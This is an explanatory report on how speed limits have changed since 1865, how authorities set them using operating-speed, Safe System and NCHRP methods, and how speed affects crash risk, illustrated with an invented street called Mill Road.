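# Speed limits and improving vehicles: why legal limits change slowly and what lowering them for safety would require

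## What speed limits are and how they have moved since 1900

A speed limit is the highest speed at which a vehicle may legally travel on a given road. Britain's 30 mph (48 km/h) limit in towns dates from 1934 and its 70 mph (113 km/h) motorway limit from 1965, when cars had weaker brakes, no airbags and no electronics to correct a skid. Both limits still apply in England. Limits elsewhere have changed more, both up and down, but seldom because cars had changed.

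The National Academies' *Managing Speed*, a late-1990s review of American practice, justifies legal speed limits mainly by externalities, meaning that a fast driver saves time while other people bear part of the risk and cost. Another reason for limits is that even drivers who want to arrive safely can misjudge the risk. A southerner who meets snow for the first time may not know what speed is safe, and some drivers underestimate how much extra speed raises the chance and severity of a crash. Limits also narrow the spread of speeds, so vehicles sharing a road come into conflict less often.

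### Defaults, signs and the margin above them

Most roads have never had a speed limit set for them individually. They have a default limit, which the law sets for a class of road and which applies unless a sign shows another. In England, for example, the default is 30 mph on a street with lamps no more than 200 yards apart. A posted limit, shown on signs for a particular stretch of road, overrides the default. Whichever limit applies, drivers must also keep to a speed that is reasonable for the conditions, so driving at 60 mph in thick fog on a 70 mph road can be illegal.

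Enforcement tolerance is the margin above the limit within which police or cameras normally take no action. Part of it allows for error in speedometers and measuring equipment. The rest is discretion, since police cannot stop everyone who is slightly over the limit. The margin is rarely in the statute that sets the limit, but it determines the speed at which a driver risks a fine.

In the United States, state legislatures set default speed limits, and each state has a basic statute that requires drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. State agencies and most local governments can create speed zones, where they post a different limit because the default does not fit. They usually do so after an engineering study, often using the 85th-percentile speed (the speed at or below which 85 percent of free-flowing vehicles travel) as the main guide. In peacetime, Congress has influenced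 limits only through highway funding. Police decide how far over the limit drivers can go before they are ticketed, but traffic judges have the final say and may dismiss tickets if they think a limit is unreasonable. The National Academies advised legislators to find out how much tolerance police already allow before setting a limit.

British ministers set the national framework, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland now control their own, according to the House of Commons Library's *Speed limits in England* (2017). The English defaults are 30 mph on lit streets, 60 mph on single carriageways, and 70 mph on dual carriageways and motorways. To set a different limit, a local authority (or National Highways, on the main trunk network) must consult, make a formal order under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and put up the correct signs. Exceeding the limit shown on a sign that breaks the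 regulations is not an offence, according to the Department for Transport's *Setting local speed limits* (2024). The offences of careless and dangerous driving impose the basic duty to drive safely. Police policy determines how far above the limit drivers can go before enforcement, and the National Police Chiefs' Council has long suggested a threshold of 10 percent plus 2 mph, or 35 mph on a 30 mph street.

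Switzerland is more centralised. The federal government sets the default limits, including 50 km/h in built-up areas and 120 km/h on motorways, and the Road Traffic Act requires drivers to adapt their speed to the circumstances. Cantonal authorities can post a different limit on a given stretch, generally based on an expert report. A federal ordinance also fixes the margin police must subtract from each reading, which is 5 km/h for most radar measurements below 100 km/h.

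### The changes and the reasons for them

| Date | Place | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | Britain | 4 mph in the country, 2 mph in towns | Danger from steam engines on the road |
| 1896 | Britain | 14 mph for "light locomotives" | Arrival of the motor car |
| 1901 | Connecticut | 12 mph in cities, 15 mph elsewhere | Growing number of cars |
| 1903 | Britain | 20 mph everywhere | Part of the first full motor-car law |
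| 1930 | Britain | No general limit for cars | Drivers ignored the old one |
| 1934 | Britain | 30 mph in built-up areas | Rising deaths and injuries |
| Second World War | United States | 35 mph nationally | Wartime saving of fuel |
| 1965 | Britain | 70 mph on all unrestricted roads | Motorway pile-ups in fog |
| 1973 | Britain | 50 mph nationally, for some months | Oil shortage |
| 1974 | United States | 55 mph nationally | Oil shortage |
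| 1987 | United States | States may allow 65 mph on rural interstates | Long western distances, mass disobedience |
| 1995 | United States | End of the national limit | Return of power to the states |
| 1980s onward | Europe | Spread of 30 km/h and 20 mph streets | Safety of people on foot and on bicycles |
| 2023 | Wales | Default on lit streets falls from 30 to 20 mph | Same |
| 2026 | Pakistan, Switzerland | Pakistan ends a temporary cut; Switzerland considers one | Fuel supply |

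The first American speed limit for cars, enacted by Connecticut in 1901, was 12 mph in cities, according to the text of the Act quoted in *Setting Speed Limits*. Many histories, including *Managing Speed*, give 8 mph, which was the figure in the original bill. *Connecticut enacts first speed-limit law* (2009) explains that Representative Robert Woodruff had proposed 8 mph in cities and 12 mph outside them, and that the legislature raised both limits before they took effect. Drivers also had to stop if a horse appeared frightened. The maximum fine was $200, at a time when an average car cost $920, but Today in CT History's *May 21* (2019) points out that nobody yet had an accurate device for measuring speed.

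Drivers almost universally ignored Britain's 20 mph limit of 1903, and the Automobile Association grew out of patrols that warned motorists of police speed traps. *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, describes how the transport minister Herbert Morrison abolished the limit in 1930, arguing that courts should punish dangerous driving rather than the breaking of an arbitrary limit. Deaths rose within a few years, and in 1934 Parliament set a 30 mph limit for built-up areas only. Oliver Stanley, then transport minister, defended the figure partly on the grounds of stopping distance, saying that a driver had some chance of saving a child who ran into the road at 20 or 30 mph but no chance at 50 or 60 mph. He also hinted that the limit might last only until pedestrians behaved better.

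Open roads remained without a speed limit until 1965. Tom Fraser, then Minister of Transport, had earlier told the Commons that motorways were much safer than other roads and that limits on them could wait. A run of crashes in fog that autumn changed this policy within weeks. Hansard (1965), the official record of Parliament, shows that in November Fraser announced a four-month trial of a 70 mph limit on every unrestricted road, to reduce the differences in speed between vehicles. The limit stayed in force, and his successor, Barbara Castle, made it indefinite on motorways in 1967 after government researchers credited it with fewer casualties. But she told MPs, "I should not like to say that it would be right for ever" (Hansard (1967)). She thought that a growing motorway network and more driving experience might one day justify a change, but did not include better cars among her reasons.

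America's 55 mph law also began as a stopgap. Before 1973, most states had a 70 mph limit on rural interstates, according to the Library of Congress (2012). The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974) was to "conserve fuel during periods of current and imminent fuel shortages". The Act barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving federal-aid highway projects in any state that allowed more than 55 mph. Nixon, in *Statement on Signing the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*, cited an estimated saving of nearly 200,000 barrels of fuel a day and did not mention crashes. The Act was to lapse by the end of June 1975, or sooner if the president declared the shortage over. Congress instead made the limit permanent, and by January 1975 its justification included safety. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1975), Gerald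 Ford credited the limit with saving lives as well as fuel.

In 1987 the House voted 217 to 206 to allow a 65 mph exception to the national 55 mph limit. The Los Angeles Times' *65 Speed Limit Voted by House* (1987) describes the vote as an "emotional showdown between the West and East", which the West won. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas had argued against keeping "laws that breed contempt for the law". Eight years later Congress repealed the national limit. Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman who supported repeal, called the limit "unnecessary meddling" (CNS Maryland, 1995). In *Statement on Signing the National Highway System Designation Act of 1995*, Clinton (1995) said he was "deeply disturbed" by the repeal, but he signed the bill because it also released more than $5 billion for roads and, as the Roanoke Times reported, Congress would certainly have overridden a veto. The permanent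 55 mph limit, the 65 mph exception and the repeal all became law as parts of large highway bills, although the House voted on the 65 mph exception separately before it was added to the bill.

Limits on town streets, by contrast, have fallen. German towns began to lower residential streets to 30 km/h in the 1980s, and in 2021 Spain made 30 km/h the default on urban streets with one lane in each direction. British councils adopted 20 mph (32 km/h) street by street. In *20mph speed limits*, the road safety charity Brake argued that this was needlessly expensive, because under a 30 mph default a council must pay for repeated signs wherever it wants 20, and that a lower default would make 20 the norm. Wales lowered its default on lit streets from 30 mph to 20 in 2023. England kept its default at 30, and its 2024 guidance warns councils against "blanket measures".

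In 2026, fuel was again the reason for several proposed or temporary cuts in speed limits. Pakistan had lowered its motorway limits to save fuel and restored the old ones in June (Pakistan Today, *Previous motorway speed limits restored*, 2026). Switzerland considered an 80 km/h motorway limit while drawing on compulsory fuel reserves, because low water on the Rhine had strained supplies (Le News, *Switzerland considers 80km/h motorway speed limit amid fuel shortage*, 2026). Proposals in Britain included rationing and a 50 mph limit (LADbible, *Government confirms who gets first priority on fuel*, 2026). Among higher limits, Texas has posted 85 mph (137 km/h) on a toll road since 2012. British ministers discussed an 80 mph motorway limit after 2010 but dropped the idea.

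Changes in vehicles influenced speed limits in the first half of this history. The 1896 law was a response to the arrival of the car, and the 20 mph limit was abolished partly because cars had become too fast for it. In the late 1930s, American cars could reach 80 to 100 mph while many states kept general limits of 35 to 45 mph, and public pressure pushed engineers towards limits closer to the speeds that people drove. These changes were mostly a response to how fast cars could go. The National Academies recommended that legislators review limits periodically, partly because vehicle safety features change, but none of the national changes since 1965 in the table began with such a review. They followed a shortage, a run of crashes or a dispute over who should govern the roads, and any evidence on safety came afterwards.

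### Ratchets, and what "tightening" can mean

A ratchet is a rule or process that lets a legal limit move in one direction, up or down, and makes it hard to move back. Britain's fuel-crisis limit is a small, clear example. In December 1973 ministers imposed 50 mph under an emergency fuel law that bypassed the usual procedure, so Parliament did not have to approve the limit specifically. Ministers had no similar shortcut for removing it. The following March, the transport minister Fred Mulley had to explain to puzzled MPs why limits "introduced very simply require a long and complicated process to reverse them" (Hansard (1974)). Cars on motorways needed one kind of regulation, and heavy lorries needed another that required a vote. The ratchet was still weak, since motorway traffic was back to 70 mph within four months. The American limit lasted far longer. Its expiry date was removed within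 a year, and after that raising the limit required a majority in Congress.

Speed limits have a ratchet only if something makes them harder to lower once they have been raised, such as a slower legal procedure, the cost of new signs, or a habit of resetting limits to match the speed traffic has reached. A run of increases is not enough to show this. By the time *Managing Speed* was published, 49 state legislatures had raised limits after the 1995 repeal, but they could lower them by the same procedure and may simply have preferred higher limits.

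"Tightening" a limit can mean lowering the number, reducing the tolerance or getting more drivers to comply with the same number. Suppose police act at 35 mph on a 30 mph street. A council could post 20 mph. Police could instead start to act at 32, with no new sign and no vote. Or the number and the tolerance could both stay the same while a camera, a narrower road or a device in the car keeps more drivers below 30.

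Posted speed limits are not always strictly enforced or obeyed. The National Academies found that residents of American neighbourhoods often secure a very low limit on their streets, which police then enforce loosely or not at all and some of the same residents break. The national 55 mph limit had a similar problem. Under federal law, states could lose up to a tenth of their highway money unless at least half of their drivers obeyed the limit. In January 1987 the Department of Transportation ruled that Arizona had not met this requirement in 1984 and would lose $510,000, the first such penalty. Three months later Congress let the states raise the limit.

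## How authorities choose the number

Engineers using the operating-speed method base a limit on how fast people already drive on the street. The Safe System method bases it on how hard a crash the people there could survive. Computer programs known as expert systems start from current traffic speeds and then correct for danger. A fourth method, cost-benefit optimisation, would set the limit that minimises the total cost of travel time, crashes, fuel and pollution. No road authority has yet adopted it, according to *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, a study for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program in the United States.

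An invented street, Mill Road, shows how far the answers can differ. It is a two-lane main road in a town, one mile long, with a 30 mph limit and 12,000 vehicles a day. Many people walk to its shops and bus stops, on narrow sidewalks right beside the traffic. The measured median speed is 32 mph, and the 85th-percentile speed is 38 mph. Over three years, police recorded 30 crashes, 13 with injuries.

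### Starting from traffic

Most American states and cities use the operating-speed method. The engineer measures the speeds of free-flowing vehicles, those not held back by other vehicles or signals, in dry weather and outside rush hour. Massachusetts asks for at least 100 vehicles in each direction and Texas for 125, according to the federal *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025). The engineer then rounds the 85th-percentile speed to the nearest 5 mph, because American signs show only multiples of five. On Mill Road, 38 mph becomes 40. The engineer may then lower the figure to account for pedestrians and the crash record, perhaps to 35 mph, but both figures are above the current limit.

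Because of rounding, a survey result of 37 mph would have made the starting point 35 mph instead of 40. On a street like this, a sample of 100 cars can easily miss the true 85th percentile by more than 1 mph in either direction.

USLIMITS2 is a Federal Highway Administration web program that suggests a speed limit for a section of road. Panels of traffic engineers and other specialists wrote its rules, and it is offered to practitioners, especially in places without experienced engineers of their own. The user enters the median and 85th-percentile speeds, the traffic volume, the length of the section and, preferably, at least three years of crash data. In towns, the user also enters information about driveways, signals, parking, pedestrians and cyclists.

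The National Academies' *Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool* (2021), better known as NCHRP Report 966, builds on those rules and comes with a spreadsheet. For most main roads, the procedure chooses among three figures:

- the 85th percentile rounded to the nearest 5 mph (40 on Mill Road);
- the 85th percentile rounded down (35);
- the median rounded to the nearest 5 mph (30).

Good conditions lead to a 40 mph limit. The limit drops to 35 mph if the road has parallel parking or more than 40 driveways and side junctions per mile. It drops to 30 mph if the road has more than 60 driveways and side junctions per mile, busy on-street parking, or many pedestrians on a narrow sidewalk with no buffer.

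Crashes enter through a comparison with similar roads. The NCHRP procedure calculates a critical rate, above which a bad record is unlikely to be chance:

Rc = Ra + K√(Ra/M) + 1/(2M)

Ra is the average crash rate on similar roads, M is the traffic over the study period in hundreds of millions of vehicle-miles, and K is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. Similar roads average about 73 injury crashes per 100 million vehicle-miles. Mill Road carried about 13.1 million vehicle-miles in three years, so M is 0.131 and the critical rate is about 116. Mill Road's rate is 99, which is below the critical rate but more than 1.3 times the average. Under the procedure, this counts as a medium crash record, which corresponds to a limit of 35 mph. The narrow sidewalks correspond to 30 mph, and the lower figure applies, so Mill Road would keep its present limit of 30 mph.

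All three figures depend on the speeds in the survey. If every driver on Mill Road went 5 mph faster, each figure would rise by 5 mph, even though the sidewalks would be just as narrow. Even on local streets and in dense city centres, Report 966 starts from the median speed and at most rounds it down.

### Starting from the human body

Under the Safe System method, the engineer lists the kinds of crash likely on a road and chooses a speed at which they should not kill or seriously injure anyone. On Mill Road, people cross between moving cars, so the engineer bases the limit on the risk of a car hitting a pedestrian. For urban roads that cars share with pedestrians and cyclists, Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a 20 mph limit with physical measures to slow traffic to that speed. The engineer uses the speed survey only to judge how much work the street needs. On Mill Road, it shows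 that the median driver is going 12 mph too fast.

A town can also change the road so that a higher limit becomes safe, for example by separating pedestrians from traffic. Grembek, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Research Synthesis for the California Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force*, describe how Dutch engineers combine safe limits with "credible" ones, which most drivers find logical for the road. The engineers start with a safe limit, and if the road looks built for faster driving, they generally prefer to change the road rather than raise the limit. The Netherlands extended its 30 km/h zones from 15.5 to 54.5 percent of urban residential streets in this way, using low-cost measures first. According to NCHRP, the method's main drawback is that it considers only safety, which some places may not accept.

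The table compares the results for Mill Road. The last column is based on the assumptions that speeds follow a bell curve and that drivers have not yet reacted to a new sign.

| Method | Limit on Mill Road | Drivers now above it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating speed, no adjustment | 40 mph | 8% |
| Operating speed, rounded down | 35 mph | 30% |
| NCHRP Report 966 | 30 mph | 63% |
| Safe System | 20 mph | 98% |

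The answers differ by up to 20 mph because the methods rest on different assumptions. Under the operating-speed method, authorities take the road and its drivers as they are and choose a limit that most drivers will obey without much policing. Under the Safe System method, they base the limit on what the human body can withstand and expect the road and its drivers to change. If the town put up a 20 mph sign and did nothing else, nearly every driver would be breaking the law. Most drivers would comply with a 40 mph sign, but their speeds would be too dangerous for people crossing, by the Safe System standard.

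The federal handbook tries to reconcile these aims through a target speed, the highest speed at which vehicles should ideally travel in a given setting. Where traffic runs 5 mph or more above the target, Schroeder and colleagues advise engineers to consider changing the road as well as posting the target speed, so fast driving does not automatically raise the limit. Where traffic runs 5 mph or more below the target, they advise a lower limit based on the slower traffic.

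### The 85th-percentile rule and its evidence

Brian Taylor and Yu Hong Hwang, in their chapter of the synthesis by Grembek and colleagues, show that the 85th-percentile rule began as a rule of thumb in the late 1930s. Many accounts instead trace it to crash research from the 1960s. In 1937 a committee of the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, observed that only one injury crash occurred for every 250,000 miles driven, and inferred that most drivers travel at safe speeds most of the time. For roads with little or no crash history, it suggested using the speed that 80 or 90 percent of vehicles did not exceed.

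In a 1938 pamphlet, Harold Hammond and Franklin Kreml chose 85 percent, assuming that this share of drivers were "sufficiently careful". They also called it "absolutely necessary" to check the result against the crash record. By 1941 the council's committee was advising that a limit should never be more than 7 mph below the 85th percentile unless the road had exceptional hidden hazards. Later writers kept the percentile but increasingly left out the crash check.

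The best-known research is a 1964 study of crashes on main rural highways by David Solomon of the federal Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon plotted the crash rate against how far a vehicle's speed was from the average and found a U-shaped curve, with the most crashes among vehicles travelling much slower or faster than average and the fewest among those near it. Supporters of the 85th percentile rule placed that speed, which is about one standard deviation above the average, within the low part of the curve. The Research Triangle Institute found a similar but shallower curve in 1970, and a report to the federal government that year used these findings to recommend the rule nationwide.

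The Solomon curve has several weaknesses. Estimates of how fast a car was going before a crash are rough, and an error can move a car that was keeping up with traffic into the very slow or very fast group. Few vehicles travel at those speeds, so a handful of misplaced cars can make the crash rate there look high. Cars slowing down to turn also count as slow, even though their drivers did not choose a low cruising speed. When the safety researcher Ezra Hauer removed turning vehicles from the analysis in 2009, the curve became much flatter. Roads with high average speeds also tend to have a wide spread of speeds, which makes it hard to tell which of the two causes the crashes. In a footnote to its 2012 guide on setting limits, the Federal Highway Administration acknowledged that the research "may not be valid under scrutiny".

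The roads Solomon studied were also rural, while many disputes about speed limits concern towns. Report 966 examined urban and suburban roads in Austin, Texas, and Washtenaw County, Michigan, and found the fewest crashes within 5 mph of the average speed. According to the National Academies, that finding is why the report added the median speed to its procedure.

Other arguments for the 85th-percentile rule don't depend on Solomon's findings. People lose respect for a law that most careful drivers break, and police have too few officers to enforce it. If 85 percent of drivers already comply, police can concentrate on the fastest 15 percent, and drivers are more likely to see the tickets as fair. Supporters also expect speeds to vary less when nearly everyone finds the limit reasonable, because some drivers obey an unrealistic limit and others don't.

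The best evidence for this defence is that changing the sign alone has little effect on how fast people drive. Between 1985 and 1992, a researcher named Parker compared 100 sites where authorities had raised or lowered the limit by 5 to 20 mph with 83 sites where they had not. Speeds changed by less than 1.5 mph on average, according to the National Academies' *Speed Limit Relationships and Practices*. Setting a limit far below the speed of traffic may therefore turn many drivers into offenders while improving safety only slightly.

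However, the rule assumes that observed speeds reflect drivers' careful judgement. Grembek and colleagues report that drivers tend to underestimate their own speed, by about 10 percent at 70 mph and up to 30 percent at 35 mph. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, about four in ten drivers admitted to going at least 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, although 90 percent disapproved of doing so. Drivers may also consider only the risk to themselves. Taylor and Hwang point out that airbags, crumple zones and automatic braking may reduce that risk faster than the risk to people outside the car. Better vehicles could therefore make drivers' chosen speeds a worse guide to safe limits on streets with pedestrians.

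### The 2017 safety board report and the federal manual

In a July 2017 study of speeding, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no strong evidence that crashes are fewest at the 85th-percentile speed on all types of road. It also warned that raising limits to match traffic could lead to higher speeds and a higher 85th percentile.

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for American road signs and signals, advised at the time that limits in speed zones should be within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. The board asked the Federal Highway Administration to remove this advice and to require engineers to consider other factors that the manual listed as optional. According to NCHRP, it also wanted engineers to check their results with an expert system and wanted the manual to include the Safe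 System approach for urban roads.

The agency adopted part of this. The manual's 11th edition took effect on 18 January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2023). In the manual, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An authority can create a speed zone only after an engineering study, and the study "shall consider the roadway context". The rest is mostly recommendation. The study should consider:

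- the roadside environment, including land use, driveways, public transport, parking, and facilities for people on foot and bicycles;
- the road's physical characteristics, such as lane width and sight distance;
- the geographic context, such as urban or rural;
- reported crashes over at least 12 months;
- the distribution of speeds, including the median and the 85th percentile;
- trends in past speed studies.

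The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) advises in its manual that the 85th-percentile speed "should not be used to set speed limits without consideration ..." on main roads in cities and suburbs, or on rural main roads that serve as a town's main street. On freeways, expressways and rural highways, the limit should still be within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed if the engineer has found no reason in the other factors for a different limit and has considered, as far as practicable, measures such as enforcement or changes to the road. Authorities can use expert systems and Safe System methods but do not have to.

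The agency revised the manual in December 2025. *Setting Speed Limits*, by the Institute of Transportation Engineers, describes the current provisions the same way, including the 5 mph advice outside towns.

States therefore have a good deal of freedom, and Texas has kept the old rule. TxDOT's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits*, from the state's transport department, advises engineers to base limits on the 85th percentile on all roads, even where it is higher than the speed that the road's design implies. Other states have moved away from it in different ways:

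- Oregon starts from the median speed in built-up areas, and Portland can post 20 mph on residential streets.
- Minnesota has let cities set limits on their own streets since 2019.
- Michigan's vehicle code recommends limits according to the number of driveways and other access points.
- Massachusetts, New York and Washington let cities adopt lower default limits, and Boston, New York City and Seattle can each set 25 mph citywide.
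- California still starts from the 85th percentile but now allows larger departures from it.

Even before these changes, many authorities did not follow the rule closely. Minnesota's Local Road Research Board (LRRB) noted that several studies support the 85th percentile but that many states post limits well below it. On the urban streets studied for Report 966, the posted limit was closer to the average speed than to the 85th percentile. Where the limit was 30 mph, the average speed was about 29 mph and the 85th percentile about 34 mph, based on the trend lines.

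### The upward ratchet and California's survey law

The 85th-percentile rule can push speed limits up repeatedly, an effect engineers call speed creep. Drivers exceed the limit, often because they expect police to allow a margin. The authority surveys their speeds and raises the limit to match. Drivers then add the same margin to the new limit, so the next survey records higher speeds and justifies another increase.

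California law gave cities a strong reason to repeat the surveys. To prevent speed traps, the state barred radar evidence on many roads unless a recent engineering and traffic survey supported the limit. Local streets and school zones were exempt. A survey was normally valid for five years, or up to ten under certain conditions. The limit had to stay near the 85th percentile speed, which the state's manual treats as the upper limit of reasonable speed, according to the California Traffic Control Devices Committee (2023). When a survey expired, a city could accept the result of a new one or keep a lower limit that police could not enforce with radar.

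Los Angeles faced this choice after surveys had expired on many of its main streets. In 2018, three years after adopting a Vision Zero programme to end traffic deaths, the city raised limits on more than 100 miles of streets so that police could use radar there again.

California's AB 43 loosened the rule from January 2022. The California Traffic Control Devices Committee's *Agenda Item Report* (2021) proposed the first changes to the state manual to match it. After a new survey, a city can now keep its existing limit or restore the previous one if an earlier survey supported that limit and the city has not added general traffic lanes. It can lower the limit by a further 5 mph where there are many pedestrians or cyclists, or on streets with a record of serious crashes. The law also permits 20 or 25 mph limits in some shopping districts and lets some surveys remain valid for up to 14 years.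 The committee's *Agenda Item Report* (2022) explains that another law, AB 1938, clarified these provisions from January 2023.

On Mill Road, the old law would have required a limit of at least 35 mph for police to use radar, but under AB 43 the city could keep the limit at 30 mph. Los Angeles used its new powers in 2022 to lower limits on more than 170 miles of streets.

### How much evidence there is for a repeating loop

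How far repeated surveys lead an authority to raise a limit depends on how much speeds rise each time the limit does. Let g be the gap between the 85th percentile speed and the limit, and let p be the rise in speeds as a share of the rise in the limit. If the authority raises the limit by g, speeds rise by pg. After the next survey, the authority can justify another increase of pg, then one of p²g, and so on. Without rounding, and with p below 1, the limit eventually rises by a total of g/(1 − p).

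On Mill Road, the limit is 30 mph and the 85th percentile speed is 38, so g is 8 mph. Suppose that p, the rise in the 85th percentile speed for each 1 mph added to the limit, is 0.15, roughly what Parker's results imply for a 10 mph change. After the first survey, the authority raises the limit to 40. The 85th percentile speed rises to 39.5, which rounds to 40, so the limit stays there. If p is 0.5, the 85th percentile speed is 43 mph at the second survey, and the authority raises the limit to 45. At the third survey it is 45.5, which rounds to 45, so the limit stops rising. The limit would keep rising indefinitely only if p were 1, meaning that drivers always exceeded the limit by the same margin.

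Most of the evidence puts p, the change in traffic speed for each 1 mph change in the limit, at or below one half. On undivided high-speed rural roads, average speeds are generally 3 to 5 mph higher for every 10 mph increase in the limit, according to the National Academies. In their comparison of urban streets, the 85th percentile speed is about 1 mph higher for each extra 1 mph in the limit. That comparison cannot show how changing the limit on one road would affect speeds there, because authorities tend to post higher limits on roads where traffic is already fast.

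There is little direct evidence from repeated surveys. Grembek and colleagues use the example of Montana's rural interstates, where Hauer examined speeds from 1979 to 2007. Speeds crept up by 10 to 15 mph over nearly two decades, even in periods when neither the law nor the road changed. Hauer suggested the 85th-percentile rule as one possible cause, and Grembek and colleagues call it "a very plausible culprit". They doubt that safer cars were responsible, because cars kept gaining safety features between 2000 and 2007 but speeds did not rise.

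Montana is a poor test of the loop. Congress and the state legislature made the main changes to its interstate limits, so the increases did not come from repeated speed surveys. The data also have a gap of about nine years, from 1986 to 1995. If speeds rose while the limit stayed the same, something other than the limit must have caused the rise.

The Los Angeles increases show that the rule could force limits up once. To show a repeating loop, researchers would need to follow the same streets through several surveys and compare them with similar streets where the limit did not change. California cities may already have much of the data, because the law required them to survey their streets repeatedly.

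Even without a repeating loop, the rule makes limits easier to raise than to lower. The 85th percentile speed on American urban streets is typically already above the limit, so a new survey is more likely to support an increase than a cut. Parker's results suggest that traffic will hardly slow down if a council lowers the limit without changing the street. Under California's old law, the council could then have had to raise the limit again or give up radar enforcement after the next survey.

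## How speed causes harm and what better vehicles change

A faster car is more likely to crash, because it travels farther before it can stop, and the crash is more violent. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk*, a review of eleven cases in which countries changed limits or introduced automatic speed control, links higher speeds to more frequent and more severe crashes. Better brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision, can prevent a crash or slow the car before impact. Crumple zones, seat belts and airbags protect only the people inside the car, and only once a crash has begun.

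### Stopping in time

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in metres per second squared. The term vt is the ground the car covers before the brakes act. The rest is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times as far to brake.

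At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car that brakes at 8 m/s², a good rate for a dry road, travels 12.1 m while braking to a stop. If it reacts in 0.5 seconds, as an automatic system might, it also travels 6.9 m before braking, for a total of 19 m. A driver who reacts in 1 second needs 26 m from the same speed, and could stop in 19 m only from about 40 km/h. Reacting half a second sooner therefore lets the car travel about 10 km/h faster and still stop in the same distance.

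If a child is in the road 19 m ahead, the driver at 40 km/h just stops in time. The driver at 50 km/h, with the same reactions and brakes, hits the child at 38 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

Speed also leaves other people less time to get out of the way, and they often overestimate how much time they have. A driver's field of view narrows with speed, to about 30 degrees at 130 km/h, according to *Road Safety Thematic Report* (Van den Berghe, 2021), a review for the European Commission.

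Better vehicles can shorten the reaction time t and raise the deceleration a, but the braking distance still grows with the square of the speed. Braking also depends on the tires' grip on the road. If ice cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s², a car that reacts in half a second needs 55 m to stop from 50 km/h.

### The force on the body

A car of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy of ½mv², and a crumple zone can absorb much of it. Van den Berghe cites the researcher Stipdonk's point that this isn't enough to save the occupants at high speed, because their bodies must also stop. A body that stops over a distance s decelerates at an average of v²/(2s). Over 0.6 m, that is about 16 times gravity from 50 km/h and about 66 times from 100 km/h. Crumple zones, belts and airbags reduce the deceleration by lengthening s, but the length of the car's front limits how far they can extend it.

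When two cars collide head-on and stay together, the lighter one's speed changes more. If a 1,000 kg city car and a 3,000 kg SUV collide this way, each travelling at 50 km/h, the city car's speed changes by 75 km/h and the SUV's by 25 km/h. Extra weight protects the people in the heavier vehicle partly by shifting risk to the people in the lighter one.

Pedestrians, who have no crumple zone, are more likely to die than car occupants in an impact at the same speed. Van den Berghe cites estimates by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik that an impact at 70 km/h kills 16 percent of car occupants and 38 percent of pedestrians, rising to 33 and 61 percent at 80 km/h.

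### The Power Model and the exponential model

The Power Model combines both kinds of harm in one formula. If the mean speed of traffic changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of crashes changes from Y₀ to

Y₁ = Y₀(V₁/V₀)ⁿ

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson used physics to propose exponents (n) of 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for fatal and serious ones, and 4 for fatal ones. The exponent for the number of people killed should be somewhat above 4, because a worse crash can kill more than one person. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) tested the model on 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well, with separate versions for urban and rural roads.

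If deaths vary with the fourth power of mean speed, cutting mean speed by 6 percent, from 50 to 47 km/h, reduces deaths by about 22 percent (0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78).

Cars have changed a good deal since most of those studies. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses only studies with data from after 2000. It also excludes studies of speed humps and other physical measures, because these change the road as well as the speed. Its best estimates of the exponent are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. With these exponents, the same 3 km/h reduction prevents 29 percent of deaths and 21 percent of injury crashes.

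Elvik and colleagues also tested an exponential model, Y₁ = Y₀e^(β(V₁ − V₀)), with β at about 0.08 per km/h for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. In this model, the effect depends on the change in speed in km/h rather than on the percentage change, as in the Power Model.

| Change in mean speed | Fall in deaths, Power Model | Fall in deaths, exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 47 km/h | 29% | 21% |
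| 110 to 107 km/h | 14% | 21% |
| 30 to 20 km/h | 89% | 55% |
| 90 to 60 km/h | 89% | 91% |

Both models fit the data closely, so the evidence doesn't settle which to use. The choice matters most when comparing roads. A 3 km/h reduction looks twice as valuable in a town as on a motorway under the Power Model, but equally valuable on both under the exponential model.

The 2019 exponents are less certain than they look. They are based on 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, and a simpler weighted average of the estimates for deaths gives an exponent of only 4.4. The fit is close partly because Elvik and colleagues averaged the estimates within bands of 10 km/h and linked the bands into a single curve. The curve is implausible at high speeds, where it implies that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, so they based their preferred figures on roads where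 the initial speed was 95 km/h or less. A range of 4 to 5.5 for deaths seems reasonable, which means the 3 km/h reduction would cut deaths by 22 to 29 percent.

All of this concerns the speed of traffic, which usually changes much less than the number on the sign.

The pattern also holds for individual drivers. In three Australian studies, researchers compared the speeds of cars that crashed with those of other cars on the same roads. When Elvik and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found a curve of the same shape, perhaps slightly less steep. The studies did not control for the kind of person who drives fast, so some of the extra risk may come from the driver rather than the speed.

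### Pedestrian risk curves

A pedestrian risk curve shows the chance of death or serious injury at each impact speed. Several early curves were far too high. One from 1997, based on a small set of crashes in Zurich, put the risk of death between 46 and 55 km/h at 60 to 100 percent, although only about 20 percent of the pedestrians hit at those speeds had died.

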